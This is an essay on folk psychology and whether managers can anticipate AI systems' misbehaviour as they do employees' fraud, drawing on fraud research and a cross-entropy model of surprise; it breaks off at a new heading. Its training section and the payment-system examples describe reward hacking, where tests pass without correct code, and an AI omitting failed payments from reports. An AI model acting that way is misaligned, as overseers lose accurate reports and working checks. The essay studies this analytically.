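# Folk psychology and the predictability of human and AI motives

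## How people read motives, and the argument that AI breaks the method

Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining and predicting what people do by their beliefs, desires and feelings. Philosophers also call it commonsense psychology or belief-desire psychology. Everyone relies on it, and managers use it to judge which employees might cause trouble and what kind. Companies now give AI systems some of the work that employees did, so it matters whether folk psychology works on AI systems too.

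Suppose a finance director, Ruth, has a clerk in her department, Tom, who pays the company's suppliers. Tom applied for a promotion in the spring, and the company gave the post to an outsider. Ruth also knows he is in debt, because he has twice asked for an advance on his salary. Nobody has told her he is planning anything, but she starts to have a fairly specific worry: Tom might invent a supplier, send the company invoices in its name and pay himself.

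Spelled out, Ruth's reasoning would go something like this. Tom wants money soon. He believes that only he reads invoices under £5,000, so he probably also believes that a run of small false invoices would get him the money. In an ordinary year his conscience and his fear of dismissal would outweigh the temptation. But he resents the company, which makes it easier for him to think it owes him the money. He is probably also ashamed of the debt, which makes him less likely to ask for help. Ruth changes the payment system so that a clerk who adds a supplier can no longer approve a payment to it.

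Most people in Tom's position don't steal, and how often managers judge such cases correctly is an empirical question. But the inference has a clear enough form, in which a person's desires set the goal, their beliefs determine how they would pursue it, and their feelings change how strongly the usual restraints hold them back. Tom's desire for money and his resentment are both motives, in the broad sense of anything that steadily inclines an agent towards some outcomes or actions.

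To reason like this, Ruth needs a theory of mind, the capacity to ascribe mental states to others. Folk psychology is the practice of using this capacity, though many philosophers use the two terms interchangeably. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) sets out the standard view that someone with the capacity can ascribe attitudes such as belief and desire, give those attitudes a content, and understand how they bear on one another. Ruth does all three when she ascribes to Tom the belief that nobody else reads the small invoices and sees that this belief would be harmless if he did not also want the money.

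People read motives in different ways. According to the same entry, people in a number of Pacific societies widely believe that knowing what others think or feel is impossible, or at least extremely difficult. When reading a picture book with a child, European and American mothers tend to say that the bear is sad, while Chinese mothers more often say that the bear has tears on his face. People also consider more than beliefs and desires when they judge someone, including stereotypes, social norms and what they know of the person's character. Ruth, for example, would worry less about Tom if she had once seen him hand in a lost wallet.

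### Three accounts of how the prediction works

Philosophers disagree about what goes on in Ruth's head when she makes her prediction. The disagreement makes no practical difference to a manager with only human staff, but it matters when the agent is not human, because the rival accounts require different things to be true of the agent.

The oldest of the accounts, theory-theory, holds that Ruth applies a theory. She tacitly knows a set of rough laws that connect situations, mental states and behaviour, though she could not write them down. Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, wrote out several. According to one, if a person desires that *p*, believes that *q* would bring about *p*, and is able to bring about *q*, then, barring conflicting desires or preferred strategies, the person brings about *q*. Put "Tom has money" for *p* and "Tom sends false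 invoices" for *q*, and the law yields Ruth's worry. The "barring" clause covers Tom's conscience and his fear of losing his job. Theory-theorists differ over where the laws come from. Some think children work them out much as scientists do, by forming hypotheses and revising them against evidence, while others think the core of the theory is innate.

A manager can apply a theory to an agent quite unlike herself. Churchland remarks that a Martian with a psychology very different from ours could still use our folk psychology to ascribe the familiar mental states to us. But the theory must be true of the agent she applies it to. Its general laws, such as the one about desires and means, might well hold for a very strange agent. People also use many narrower generalisations, such as that debt makes people want money or that losing a promotion makes them bitter. These are facts about human beings,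 and Ruth drew most of her conclusions about Tom from facts like these.

According to simulation theory, Ruth predicts what Tom will do by imagining herself in his position rather than by applying stored laws. She pictures herself in debt and disappointed, with the supplier list open in front of her. Her ordinary decision-making processes then run "off-line", producing a prediction about Tom instead of an action of her own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) describes the stages proposed by Alvin Goldman, one of the theory's main defenders. The person undergoes the simulated state, recognises by introspection what kind of state it is, and then attributes it to the other person. The entry borrows an analogy from Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols, in which an engineer can predict how an aeroplane will behave in certain weather either by calculating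 from aerodynamic theory or by building a model of the plane and observing what it does. Simulation is like the second method, with Ruth's own mind as the model.

A model is only useful if it resembles the thing it stands for. In 1987 the philosopher Daniel Dennett used this point to object to the idea that people understand one another by simulation. If he pretends to be a suspension bridge and wonders what he will do when the wind blows, his answer depends on how much physics he knows, so the pretence adds nothing to the theory. Jane Heal and Goldman agreed that simulating a radically different system, such as a bridge, requires a theory of it. But they replied that human beings are similar enough to one another that a person can run the process in herself and observe the result.

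Heal described another limit on simulation, which applies even between people. Simulation works when one thought leads to another in a way that makes sense, but not when the cause is merely physical. For example, it works for a man who decides to call a restaurant because he wants sushi and believes the restaurant delivers it. But if Tom had taken an unfamiliar drug, Ruth would have to look up its effects, because she could not discover them by imagining that she had taken it.

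Errors in simulation tend to be egocentric. The person simulating must make an effort to replace her own beliefs and preferences with the other person's, and when she does this incompletely, she attributes to the other person what she herself would think or want. Psychologists have documented a common case, the "curse of knowledge", in which people assume that others know what they know. Simulation theorists count such errors as evidence for their view, because they would expect people who use their own minds as models to make them. If Ruth simulated an agent very unlike herself, she would still get an answer, but it would describe her rather than the agent, and she couldn't tell this from the simulation alone.

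The remaining account requires less of the agent than either of these. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) distinguishes several strategies for predicting what a thing will do. One can take the physical stance and work out its behaviour from its material make-up and the laws of physics. One can also take the design stance, ignoring the material and assuming that the thing will do what its maker designed it to do, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without opening the case. The intentional stance is for things too complicated for either. One treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its place in the world and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further those wants.

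Dennett illustrates how much this achieves with a telephone call. A woman's husband calls to say he will be home within the hour and is bringing his boss to dinner, and she asks him to pick up a bottle of wine on the way. Anyone who overhears her half of the conversation can predict that a car will stop in the drive within the hour and that two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. A physicist working from particles would need an astronomical calculation to predict the same thing. But the stance cannot predict the exact words of a politician's speech, and it is less reliable when people are tired, hold contradictory beliefs or deceive themselves, because it assumes that people are more rational than anyone fully is.

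The method works on any agent, human or not, that is rational enough for the purpose and whose goals the observer guesses correctly. Dennett applies it to chess computers. A player who assumes that the machine is trying to avoid losing its rook can often predict that it will leave a knight alone, without knowing anything about its circuits. People's goals are easy to guess because there is a familiar list of basic desires to start from (survival, freedom from pain, food, comfort and a few others), and anyone who attributes a bizarre or self-destructive desire to someone needs what Dennett calls a special story to explain it. A chess computer's goal is even easier to guess, because everybody knows that its programmers wanted it to win. But if they had built it to make games last as long as possible, it would pursue that aim just as rationally, and an opponent who assumed it was trying to win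 would keep mispredicting its moves until he noticed what they had in common.

### Whether folk psychology is true at all

Churchland raised a more radical doubt. He is an eliminative materialist, so he thinks folk psychology is such a defective theory that a finished neuroscience will replace it and drop beliefs and desires from its account of what exists. He objects partly that the theory leaves too much unexplained, including sleep, memory, mental illness, learning and even how a fielder catches a ball on the run. He also objects to its record. People once explained the wind by its anger and the sea by its fury, and have since had to give up such explanations for everything except the higher animals. Even there, Churchland argues, we explain one another hardly better than Sophocles did. The usual reply is that folk psychology works. Churchland himself grants that the average person predicts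 other people's behaviour with remarkable success. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* summarises a further reply from defenders such as Terence Horgan and James Woodward, that a theory can be incomplete without being radically false. For a manager, the usual reply is enough. Ruth doesn't need to explain sleep, and if neuroscientists one day describe Tom's resentment in quite different terms, she will still have been right to change the payment system.

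Folk psychology's success with people does not guarantee success elsewhere. In 1983 Stich argued that people ascribe beliefs by tacitly comparing others with themselves, which makes folk psychology a local theory, unfit to predict what he called exotic subjects, such as animals and very young children. Dennett applies the intentional stance far more broadly, even to clams. Both were writing long before language models existed. These models are exotic in a way neither had to consider, because they write fluently in the first person about what they want and learned to do so through a process that resembles no human upbringing.

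### How a language model gets its behaviour

A language model is a mathematical function. It takes in text, broken into words and parts of words, and gives a probability for every word or part of a word that might come next. Billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, determine those probabilities. Before training, the weights are random and the output is gibberish.

The first stage of training is pre-training. The training program takes a passage from a vast body of mostly human text and has the model assign probabilities to the next word. It then computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually follows. The penalty is about 0.7 if that probability was one half, and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The program adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this across trillions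 of words. To predict human writing well, a model has to learn a great deal about the people who wrote it. For example, it can better predict the next line of a resentful employee's email if it has captured, in some form, how resentful employees write. A model that has learned such patterns can produce text in the voice of many different characters.

At this point the model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or carry out tasks. Post-training, the later stage, adjusts it to do so. Developers usually begin with examples of good replies, which the model learns to imitate in much the same way as before. They then have the model produce its own replies and give each one a score, called the reward. The score may come from human raters, from a second model trained to imitate human ratings, or from an automatic check, such as whether code the model wrote passes a set of tests.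 The training program adjusts the weights so that replies like the high-scoring ones become more likely and replies like the low-scoring ones less likely.

In training, a reward is a number that the training program uses to alter the model. It differs from a salary, which a worker receives, wants and can spend, because the alteration happens whether or not anything in the model represents the number or aims at it. Training strengthens whatever tendency produced the high-scoring output, and more than one tendency can produce the same output. Suppose that a model writes programs and gets a high score whenever they pass the tests. A tendency to write correct programs would produce high scores, but so would a tendency to do whatever makes the tests pass. As long as the tests are good enough, both tendencies lead to the same scores. The difference appears only when the model meets a situation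 that training did not contain, such as a task with a faulty test. How learned behaviour carries over to new situations is called generalisation.

Dennett's design stance is of limited help here. It can predict what an alarm clock will do because somebody decided what the clock should do and arranged its parts to do it. The developers of a language model choose the training text, the scoring method and the size of the network, but they do not set the individual weights. Nobody writes the model's motives into it, if "motive" is the right word for its steady inclinations. The word need not imply that an AI system feels anything.

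### The argument

With these pieces in place, the worry about AI systems in the workplace takes the form of an argument in five steps.

1. Shared psychology lets managers anticipate the kinds of misbehaviour that employees commit.
2. Organisations build their controls around those kinds of misbehaviour.
3. AI systems have motives unlike human ones.
4. The differences run in directions that people do not anticipate.
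5. So managers' intuition and organisations' existing controls will miss misbehaviour by AI systems.

The opening claim is only about kinds of misbehaviour, so it is weaker than it may look. Ruth needs to know that clerks with access to payments sometimes steal, and roughly what drives them to it, but she doesn't need to know that Tom will. This general knowledge is enough to design an organisational control, a rule or procedure meant to prevent or detect error and misconduct. Her change to the payment system is one example. Another is the rule at many banks that staff must take two consecutive weeks of leave, since a fraud that needs daily attention tends to come to light while the person running it is away.

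The argument needs two separate claims, that AI motives differ from human ones and that the differences surprise people. A difference that everyone expects does little harm. Nobody expects a language model to steal to pay off a mortgage, so a manager can ignore that possibility. The trouble would come from motives she never thought to consider. Training could produce such motives, because the scoring procedure may strengthen tendencies that no employee has ever had. But training also gives us reason to doubt that there are many of them, because most of what a model learns from is a record of people explaining themselves.

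How much a strange motive would hurt prediction depends on which account of folk psychology is right. If Ruth predicts by simulation, an agent's being unlike her is itself a problem, because her own mind is the only model she has. If she takes the intentional stance, she can predict even a very unfamiliar agent as long as she guesses its goals correctly, so the argument rests mainly on the claim that she will guess wrong. If theory-theory is right, the difficulty is somewhere in between, because she could learn generalisations about AI systems as she once did about people, but she would first need the chance to observe those systems.

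The conclusion also has two parts, and the part about controls depends on an assumption missing from the numbered steps, that a control designed with one motive in mind fails against another. Ruth based her new rule on what she imagined about Tom's debts and resentment, but it would also stop a clerk who set up a false supplier for a dare.

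## How well managers anticipate employee misbehaviour

Ruth's worry about Tom rested on what she knew about one clerk. The argument opens with a more general premise, that shared psychology lets managers anticipate the kinds of misbehaviour employees commit. Auditors and fraud investigators have worked on roughly this assumption for decades and have a standard way of setting it out.

### The fraud triangle

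In the early 1950s the American criminologist Donald Cressey interviewed people imprisoned for embezzlement. He concluded that people in positions of trust steal when three conditions are met. They have a problem, typically a financial one, that they feel unable to share. They realise their position lets them solve it in secret. And they justify the theft to themselves, for instance by calling it a loan. Auditors call these conditions pressure, opportunity and rationalisation, or together the "fraud triangle". Schuchter and Levi (2015), in *Beyond the Fraud Triangle*, note that Cressey never used that name himself and that much of the idea came from an earlier writer, Svend Riemer. The triangle has nevertheless become conventional wisdom in accounting, and American and international auditing standards draw on it.

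The triangle is folk psychology in an organised form. Pressure corresponds to an urgent desire. Opportunity depends partly on belief, because Tom can't be tempted by an opening he hasn't noticed. Rationalisation weakens the feelings, mainly guilt, that would otherwise hold him back. *The "Fraud Triangle"*, a short guide from the Minnesota Office of the State Auditor, gives gambling as a common pressure and "They don't pay me enough" as a typical rationalisation. Most people could have thought of these examples themselves. Ruth didn't need training in fraud to consider all three parts of the triangle when she reasoned about Tom.

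Writers on fraud disagree about how opportunity, pressure and rationalisation combine. Some add them, so that a desperate enough clerk might steal even with little opportunity, while others multiply them. If Tom scores 3 for opportunity, 5 for pressure and 0 for rationalisation, adding gives 8, which might be enough for him to commit fraud. Multiplying gives 0, which means he won't steal however much he needs the money. Schuchter and Levi object that nobody has shown how to put numbers on any of these elements. They also conclude from their interviews with convicted Swiss and Austrian fraudsters that more of one element can make up for less of another.

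Cressey studied only people who had stolen, so his work cannot show how many others meet all the conditions and stay honest. Not all of his findings have held up, either. For *Looking Back at Other People's Money*, Klenowski and Copes (2013) interviewed 25 men in federal prison for crimes committed at work. About half mentioned no problem they had felt unable to share. The evidence that the men had talked themselves into the crime was much stronger. A manager would have little trouble understanding a man who steals simply because he wants more money, and auditors now count ordinary incentives as "pressure" too. But this broader definition makes the triangle hard to refute, because almost any human motive for fraud fits it.

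Critics also object that the fraud triangle presents individual employees as the source of moral risk. *The construction of the risky individual and vigilant organization*, by Morales, Gendron and Guénin-Paracini, traces how it came to do so. Employers can create the pressure and the grievance themselves, and in one case a researcher measured the result.

### Theft after a pay cut

In *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity*, Greenberg (1990) studied a manufacturer in the American Midwest that had lost two large contracts. Instead of laying anyone off, the company cut pay by 15% for ten weeks at two of its plants. A third plant, which did not depend on the contracts, kept its normal pay. The company asked Greenberg to assess the effects of the cut, including any effect on theft, so someone in management had evidently already considered that possibility.

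Greenberg chose at random how staff at each of the two plants would be told about the cut. At one, the company president spent an hour and a half with them. He showed charts of the company's cash flow, explained that the cut would avoid layoffs, said repeatedly how sorry he was and took questions for about an hour. At the other, a vice-president met staff for about fifteen minutes. He gave the lost contracts as the reason, did not apologise, and offered to answer one or two questions before he caught a plane.

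Each week for thirty weeks, headquarters staff who did not know what Greenberg expected to find counted the tools and supplies at all three plants. They calculated the percentage that had disappeared without a known cause such as waste, sales or ordinary use. The plants had similar rates before the pay cut and after normal pay returned. During the cut, the rate averaged 3.7% at the plant with normal pay, 5.7% where the president had explained the decision and 8.9% where the vice-president had hurried away. At this last plant, 12 of the 52 remaining workers resigned during the cut, compared with one at the other two plants combined.

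Both groups had lost the same share of their pay, so financial need alone can't explain the difference. Greenberg's questionnaires suggest that resentment can explain it. On a scale from 20 to 90, the workers who had received the brief announcement rated the fairness of their pay at 57 before the cut and 40 during it. The ratings of those who had heard the president hardly changed. Most managers would expect such resentment from people who lose money and feel that nobody cares.

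Greenberg acknowledged that only two plants had the pay cut, and that they may have differed in some way he did not know about. The announcements differed in length, warmth and the rank of the speaker, and he couldn't tell which of these mattered. Nor could he tell whether the thieves wanted the goods for themselves or just wanted the company to lose them. Other research suggests that pay and theft are not always so clearly linked. *Correlates of Employee Theft* surveyed staff at 18 fast-food restaurants about the theft they had seen and their opinions of their workplace. The amount of theft they had seen was related to how fair they thought the company's procedures were and how wrong they thought stealing was, but not to whether they thought their pay was fair. A manager who expected theft there simply because wages were low would have predicted it poorly.

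### Warning signs

Greenberg had only one figure a week for each plant, so he could not trace the missing stock to particular workers. A company that wants to know who is stealing often looks for red flags, observable signs that investigators associate with employee fraud. The largest collection of data on them comes from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. The investigators who had handled the cases marked which of 20 listed behaviours the fraudster had shown.

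At least one behaviour applied in 84% of cases. The most common was living beyond one's means, at 39%, and it has been since ACFE began collecting these data in 2008. Financial difficulties followed at 29%, unusually close ties to a supplier or customer at 17%, and unwillingness to share duties at 12%. In addition, 45% of the fraudsters had some trouble at work before or during the fraud, and 11% had missed a raise or a promotion. Tom, who had debts and lost a promotion, would be counted in both sets of figures.

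These figures probably overstate how many fraudsters give themselves away. Investigators filled in the survey after closing the case, when they already knew who was guilty, and people are more likely to remember a colleague's new car as a warning sign once they know he stole. Some flags also result from the fraud. A clerk may live beyond his salary because he is spending what he stole, and that sign would not have appeared before he began. The choice of cases probably inflates the figures further. ACFE asked each investigator about the largest case he or she had recently investigated, and accepted only cases in which the investigator was reasonably sure who had done it, so careful thieves who showed no signs are more likely to be missing. The typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it, so people were slow to act on whatever signs there were.

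Past conduct does little to help managers predict fraud. ACFE found that 85% of the fraudsters had no known history of discipline for fraud. According to Security Management's *New Report Highlights Limitations of Relying on Background Screening as Fraud Prevention* (2026), 88% had passed their pre-employment checks with no concerns raised.

The most serious gap in the data is that they include no honest employees. To judge how strongly a flag suggests fraud, a manager also needs to know how often honest employees show one. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, 10 of whom commit fraud. Suppose 84% of the fraudsters show a flag, as in ACFE's survey, and 20% of the honest employees do too. The 20% is an assumption, but many honest people have money trouble or get divorced.

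| | Shows a flag | Shows no flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters | 8.4 | 1.6 | 10 |
| Honest staff | 198 | 792 | 990 |
| Total | 206.4 | 793.6 | 1,000 |

Of the roughly 206 people with a flag, about 8 are fraudsters. That is 4%, compared with 1% across the whole company and only 0.2% among people without a flag, so the manager could reasonably use flags to decide whose accounts to check first. But if she accused everyone with a flag, she would be wrong 24 times out of 25. Even if only 5% of honest staff showed a flag, instead of the assumed 20%, six out of seven flagged people would be innocent.

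A manager could try to narrow down the possibilities by asking people directly. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined the results of 206 papers in which 24,483 people judged whether someone was lying, without equipment or special training. They were right 54% of the time on average, when guessing would have given 50%. They tended to believe what they heard, so they correctly judged 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies. Professional experience does not seem to help, since police officers, detectives and judges do no better than students.

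If the manager questioned all 206 flagged people and judged their answers as accurately as the average person in these experiments, she would disbelieve about 4 of the 8 fraudsters and about 77 of the 198 honest people. Around 5% of the people she disbelieved would be fraudsters, compared with 4% of all those flagged.

A manager has some advantages over the people in these experiments, who judged strangers, usually from less than a minute of speech. Seeing or hearing the speaker beforehand raised accuracy from about 52% to 56% in studies that tested its effect. Bond and DePaulo left out studies in which the observer and speaker already knew each other, so years of working together might help more. But observers judged speakers truthful less often when the speakers had a strong incentive to be believed, so an honest clerk who fears for his job may well look guilty.

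### What people think moves others

Managers may misjudge what employees in general want, as well as what individuals want. Heath (1999), in *On the Social Psychology of Agency Relationships*, found that people overestimate how much others care about things like pay and job security, and underestimate how much they care about things like learning and doing something worthwhile. He called this the extrinsic incentives bias.

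In one of Heath's studies, 74 business students ranked eight possible motives for themselves and then predicted how other groups would rank them. Only 22% of the students ranked an external incentive, such as pay or security, first for themselves, but 85% predicted that telephone service staff at Citibank would do so. They expected the staff to rank pay first and learning new things last, but the staff ranked pay seventh and learning third. Heath had offered $10 to every student whose predictions were accurate enough. About half expected to win it, but only 12% did. If they had assumed that everyone else would share their own ranking, 62% would have won.

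Heath's students relied on a theory about what service staff want. They would have done better to project more of their own motives on to the staff. This is odd because critics of simulation usually complain that people project too much of themselves on to others.

Heath considered whether the bias arose just because the students liked to think themselves nobler than other people. He had them rate how admirable each motive was, and the bias remained after he controlled for these ratings. In another study, the bias was stronger when students disliked the job of the person they were predicting. Heath suggests that someone who finds accounting dull can easily imagine an accountant working for the money but has trouble imagining one who enjoys balance sheets.

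Students might lack experience of managing people, so Heath also surveyed 25 managers and 29 service representatives who worked together every day at a Citibank call centre. The managers picked out representatives who seemed to care most about pay and schedules, others who seemed to care most about the work itself, and others who seemed typical. They then predicted how each would rate a list of motives. Compared with the representatives' own answers, 83% of the managers overestimated how much external incentives mattered to the typical representative, and 95% did so for the representative they had picked as caring about pay. When the managers made predictions about a typical fellow manager, 95% made the same mistake.

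Heath's evidence comes from what people say about their own motives, and people may not know how much they care about a salary they have long taken for granted. He concedes that he has not proved which side is wrong, but points out that the task was to predict what the others would say, and most people failed at it. He also asked about reasons for working, not for stealing. Because he supplied the list of motives, his studies show that people give familiar motives the wrong weight, but not that they would leave any out.

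### Milgram's forecasters

Predictions about obedience have been much further off. In 1961 and 1962, the Yale psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give another person an electric shock for every mistake in a learning test, raising the voltage each time, up to 450 volts. The other person was an actor and received no shocks. If a volunteer hesitated, the experimenter told him to go on. Blass (1999), in *The Milgram Paradigm After 35 Years*, recounts that Milgram asked 40 psychiatrists how many volunteers would continue to the end. The psychiatrists predicted about 0.1% and a group of Yale students predicted 1.2%, but 65% continued to the end in the best-known versions of the experiment.

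Later forecasters, who had read Milgram's own description of his method, came closer, predicting on average that 34% to 44% of the volunteers would obey fully. Mixon, the psychologist who collected those predictions, argued that the volunteers' situation was less alarming than outsiders usually imagine. The experimenter had told them that the shocks were painful but not dangerous, and they had some reason to trust a scientist in a university laboratory. None of Mixon's readers predicted full obedience when he changed the description to make clear that the victim was in danger, but 90% did when it gave hardly any sign of harm.

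If Mixon is right, the volunteers were less cruel and easier to predict than Milgram supposed. In a review of Mixon's work, Hamilton replied that the volunteers still gave the shocks, whatever they believed. She compared them to employees who make an unsafe product and assume that the company would never endanger its customers for profit. Blass lists repetitions of the experiment in which from 28% to 91% of people obeyed to the end, and even 28% is more than 200 times what the psychiatrists predicted.

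The psychiatrists must have known that people sometimes do terrible things under orders, since the Second World War had ended less than twenty years earlier. But they underestimated how often ordinary people would do so and overestimated how much pressure it would take. Mixon's results suggest that one reason is that a forecaster who misjudges what someone believes about a situation will probably misjudge their behaviour too.

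### Individuals and kinds

Managers are poor at predicting which employee will misbehave and when, but much better at listing the kinds of misbehaviour to guard against, which requires far less knowledge. To predict whether Tom will submit false invoices, his manager Ruth would need to know how badly he wants the money, how strong his conscience is, how likely he thinks he is to get away with it, and how all of this will change over the coming year. She can put false invoices on her list without knowing any of this.

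Suppose that each of the 1,000 employees in the earlier example has an independent 1% chance of committing fraud. A manager who predicts that a randomly chosen employee will commit fraud has a 99% chance of being wrong, but would almost certainly be right to predict that at least one of the 1,000 will. The chance that all of them stay honest is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000.

The types of fraud are also fairly stable. ACFE has collected nearly 25,000 cases over thirty years and reports that the methods still generally fall into well-established categories. In the 2026 survey, 90% of cases involved the theft or misuse of the employer's assets, 45% involved corruption and 6% involved false financial statements, with some cases in more than one category. Billing schemes, which include the kind of false invoicing that Ruth feared, appeared in 21%. The proportions are less stable,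 as corruption featured in only 10% of cases in 1996, though the early surveys covered only the United States, which may explain part of the change.

These records can't settle the matter, because investigators mostly find what they know how to look for. A kind of fraud that nobody had thought of might never reach ACFE. Even when a kind of fraud is on the list, organisations may not act on it. More than half of the frauds in the 2026 survey happened because the organisation lacked the necessary controls or someone overrode them, and 80% of the organisations changed their controls afterwards. Some of their managers may never have thought of the fraud, and others may have decided that preventing it wasn't worth the cost.

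Heath's and Milgram's results suggest that a manager's list is likely to leave out some misbehaviour that comes from motives such as pride or obedience. If she thinks that employees care mainly about money, she may protect the payment system well but overlook an engineer who hides a fault because he is proud of his design, or a clerk who pays a doubtful invoice because a director told him to. But neither case is hard to understand once somebody mentions it, and she can add both to the list without learning anything new about human nature.

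Much of the list comes from experience. Ruth could get the idea of a false supplier from other companies that had lost money to such schemes and from auditors who had written about them. It is hard to tell how much managers rely on this record and how much on their own grasp of psychology. None of these researchers asked managers to write down the misbehaviour they expected and then compared the list with what happened. But the premise requires only that psychology and experience together cover most of what human employees do, and in the case of fraud they seem to.

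## What would make a motive alien, and when strange means unpredictable

The next two steps of the argument are that AI systems have motives unlike human ones and that people do not anticipate the differences. The many examples of odd behaviour by AI systems do not by themselves establish either claim, because a system can behave oddly with no motive behind it, and an agent with very odd motives may be easy to predict once someone has watched it for a while.

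### Errors and motives

Suppose Ruth's company moves Tom to another job and has an AI system pay the suppliers. In its first week, the system pays one of them £1,950 instead of £1,590. This mistake doesn't suggest that the system was inclined to overpay. It is more like a language model miscounting the letters in a word, an error that reflects no motive and happens partly because these models do not take in text letter by letter.

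Researchers who study industrial safety make the same distinction for people. *Predicting Errors, Violations, and Safety Participation Behavior at Nuclear Power Plants* separates errors, which are unintended results of slips, lapses and mistakes, from violations, which are deliberate departures from safety rules. Errors depend more on cognitive limits, such as how efficiently someone processes information, while violations depend more on social and psychological factors, such as attitude. A manager therefore has to make different changes to reduce each.

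Consistency alone can't distinguish a motive from a lack of ability in an AI system, because a lack of ability can be as steady as a motive. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) examined repeated attempts at the same tasks by models from 11 families. When a model failed a task every time, it tended to take the same wrong path, which the paper treats as a sign that the model lacked the ability. When a model sometimes succeeded, its method varied more between attempts, and it failed when it drifted away from methods that work.

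A better test is to give the system help. If the system is misreading figures, wrong amounts should become rarer when Ruth adds a tool that reads them reliably. If it were inclined to favour a particular supplier, better tools would only make it better at doing so, and it might find a new way after she blocked the old one. A system that misreads figures would have no reason to look for a workaround. Habits with no further aim, such as some models' tendency to mention goblins, are harder to classify, because the system has nothing to pursue by another route. They still count as motives in the broad sense if they persist when the model could easily do otherwise.

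Errors cost money too, and Ruth needs controls against them. But they do not show that AI systems have motives unlike ours.

### Content, cause and trigger

When an AI system does have a stable motive, that motive may be strange in its aim, its origin, or the situations that trigger it.

A motive is alien in content if people would not think of its aim. Ruth's payment system might hold back a few invoices each week so that the number it pays is always prime. Clerks don't want that, and Ruth probably wouldn't think to check for it.

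A motive is alien in cause if its aim is familiar but its source is not. For example, the system might leave failed payments out of its weekly report. A nervous clerk might do the same for fear of blame, but the system would do it because reports that mentioned fewer problems got higher scores in training. Ruth already compares the weekly report with the bank statement because she knows about nervous clerks, and this check works just as well on the system. Promising not to blame anyone might have no effect on the system, though.

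A motive is alien in its trigger if a familiar tendency appears in situations where nobody would expect it. People expect clerks to skip checks late on a Friday, but the system might skip them whenever a file name contains the word "final", because in training somebody had always checked such files already. Ruth would rightly worry about skipped checks but would look for them on the wrong invoices.

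Real systems are sensitive to unexpected details in a similar way, at least in the errors they make. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on customer-service requests and general research tasks. The researchers reworded each task in five ways that kept its meaning. For example, "cancel my subscription" might become "end my plan". Many models did worse on the reworded tasks, although most coped well when the researchers made their tools fail at random. Most human clerks would have far more trouble with a broken computer than with a reworded request.

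An unfamiliar cause is the least troubling of these for a manager, as long as the behaviour stays familiar. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a similar point in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, replying to the argument that training leaves AI systems with a tangle of strange drives. People's behaviour also comes from a tangle of heuristics, so he thinks the test should be how far the whole system's behaviour departs from a person's. He compares AI systems to image classifiers, which can misread a picture after changes that would fool no person and may still be reliable enough to use.

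But Carlsmith also thinks that the less human-like a motive is, the harder it will be for people to predict how it will apply in a new case. In the example of the weekly report, Ruth's knowledge of clerks would have served her well until a payment failed and the bank was plainly at fault. A nervous clerk would probably report that failure, because he would have nothing to fear. A system that had learned to keep lists of problems short might leave this one out too.

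### Strange is not the same as random

A system that always pays a prime number of invoices is strange but regular. Once Ruth noticed the pattern, she could predict each week that the number would be prime. Information theory has separate measures for how irregular an agent's behavior is and how wrong an observer is about it.

If Ruth gave an event probability *q*, her surprise when it happens is −log₂ *q* bits. An event she gave a 50% chance brings 1 bit of surprise, and one she gave a 1% chance brings about 6.6 bits. Pre-training applies the same penalty to a language model's predictions, but with a different logarithm base.

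Now suppose that an agent misbehaves from time to time. Let *p* stand for the true probabilities that one motive or another lies behind an incident, and *q* for the probabilities Ruth expects. Her average surprise over many incidents is called the cross-entropy, and it equals a sum of two parts:

−Σ *p* log₂ *q* = H(*p*) + KL(*p*‖*q*)

The entropy, H(*p*) = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, is the surprise that would remain if Ruth knew the true probabilities. It measures the agent's own irregularity. She can't reduce it by keeping better statistics, but she might if she found a sign, such as a word in a file name, that showed which motive would guide the agent next. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(*p*‖*q*) = Σ *p* log₂ (*p*/*q*), is the extra surprise she gets because her psychology of the agent is wrong and leads her to expect the wrong probabilities. It is never negative, and it is zero only when *q*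 matches *p*, so she can eliminate it by learning the true probabilities.

The following table applies this to an employee and an AI system, with invented numbers.

| Motive behind the incident | Ruth expects | Her surprise if it occurs | Employee | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greed | 50% | 1.00 bits | 45% | 10% |
| Resentment | 30% | 1.74 bits | 30% | 5% |
| Fatigue | 19% | 2.40 bits | 20% | 5% |
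| Other | 1% | 6.64 bits | 5% | 80% |

The average surprise is the sum of each motive's surprise multiplied by how often that motive actually occurs. For the AI system, this is 0.10 × 1.00 + 0.05 × 1.74 + 0.05 × 2.40 + 0.80 × 6.64, or 5.62 bits.

| | Average surprise | Agent's own irregularity | Avoidable surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 1.78 bits | 1.72 bits | 0.06 bits |
| AI system | 5.62 bits | 1.02 bits | 4.60 bits |

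The AI system is more regular than the employee, because four in five of its incidents fall under the same heading. Yet it surprises Ruth about three times as much. Most of that surprise is avoidable, much of it without understanding the system at all. If she raised "other" from 1% to 10% and reduced the rest in proportion, her average surprise at the AI system would fall to about 3.0 bits. Her surprise at the employee would also fall slightly, since 1% was too low for him too.

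The example makes learning look easier than it is, because it lumps everything unforeseen into "other". If "other" is a single habit, Ruth will learn what to expect from a few incidents. But if it contains a hundred equally likely motives, counting them separately adds 0.80 × log₂ 100, or about 5.3 bits, to the system's entropy, bringing it to 6.3 bits. Splitting the employee's "other" the same way would bring his entropy only to about 2.1 bits, so the AI system would now be much less regular than the employee.

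Ruth would also learn slowly, because she would have to see most of the hundred motives at work, and she would learn about each one from an incident that had already happened. She would have to recognise these incidents too, and a week in which the system paid 83 invoices does not look like one. If the developers then replaced the model with a new version, she might have to start again.

### Whether AI systems fail consistently

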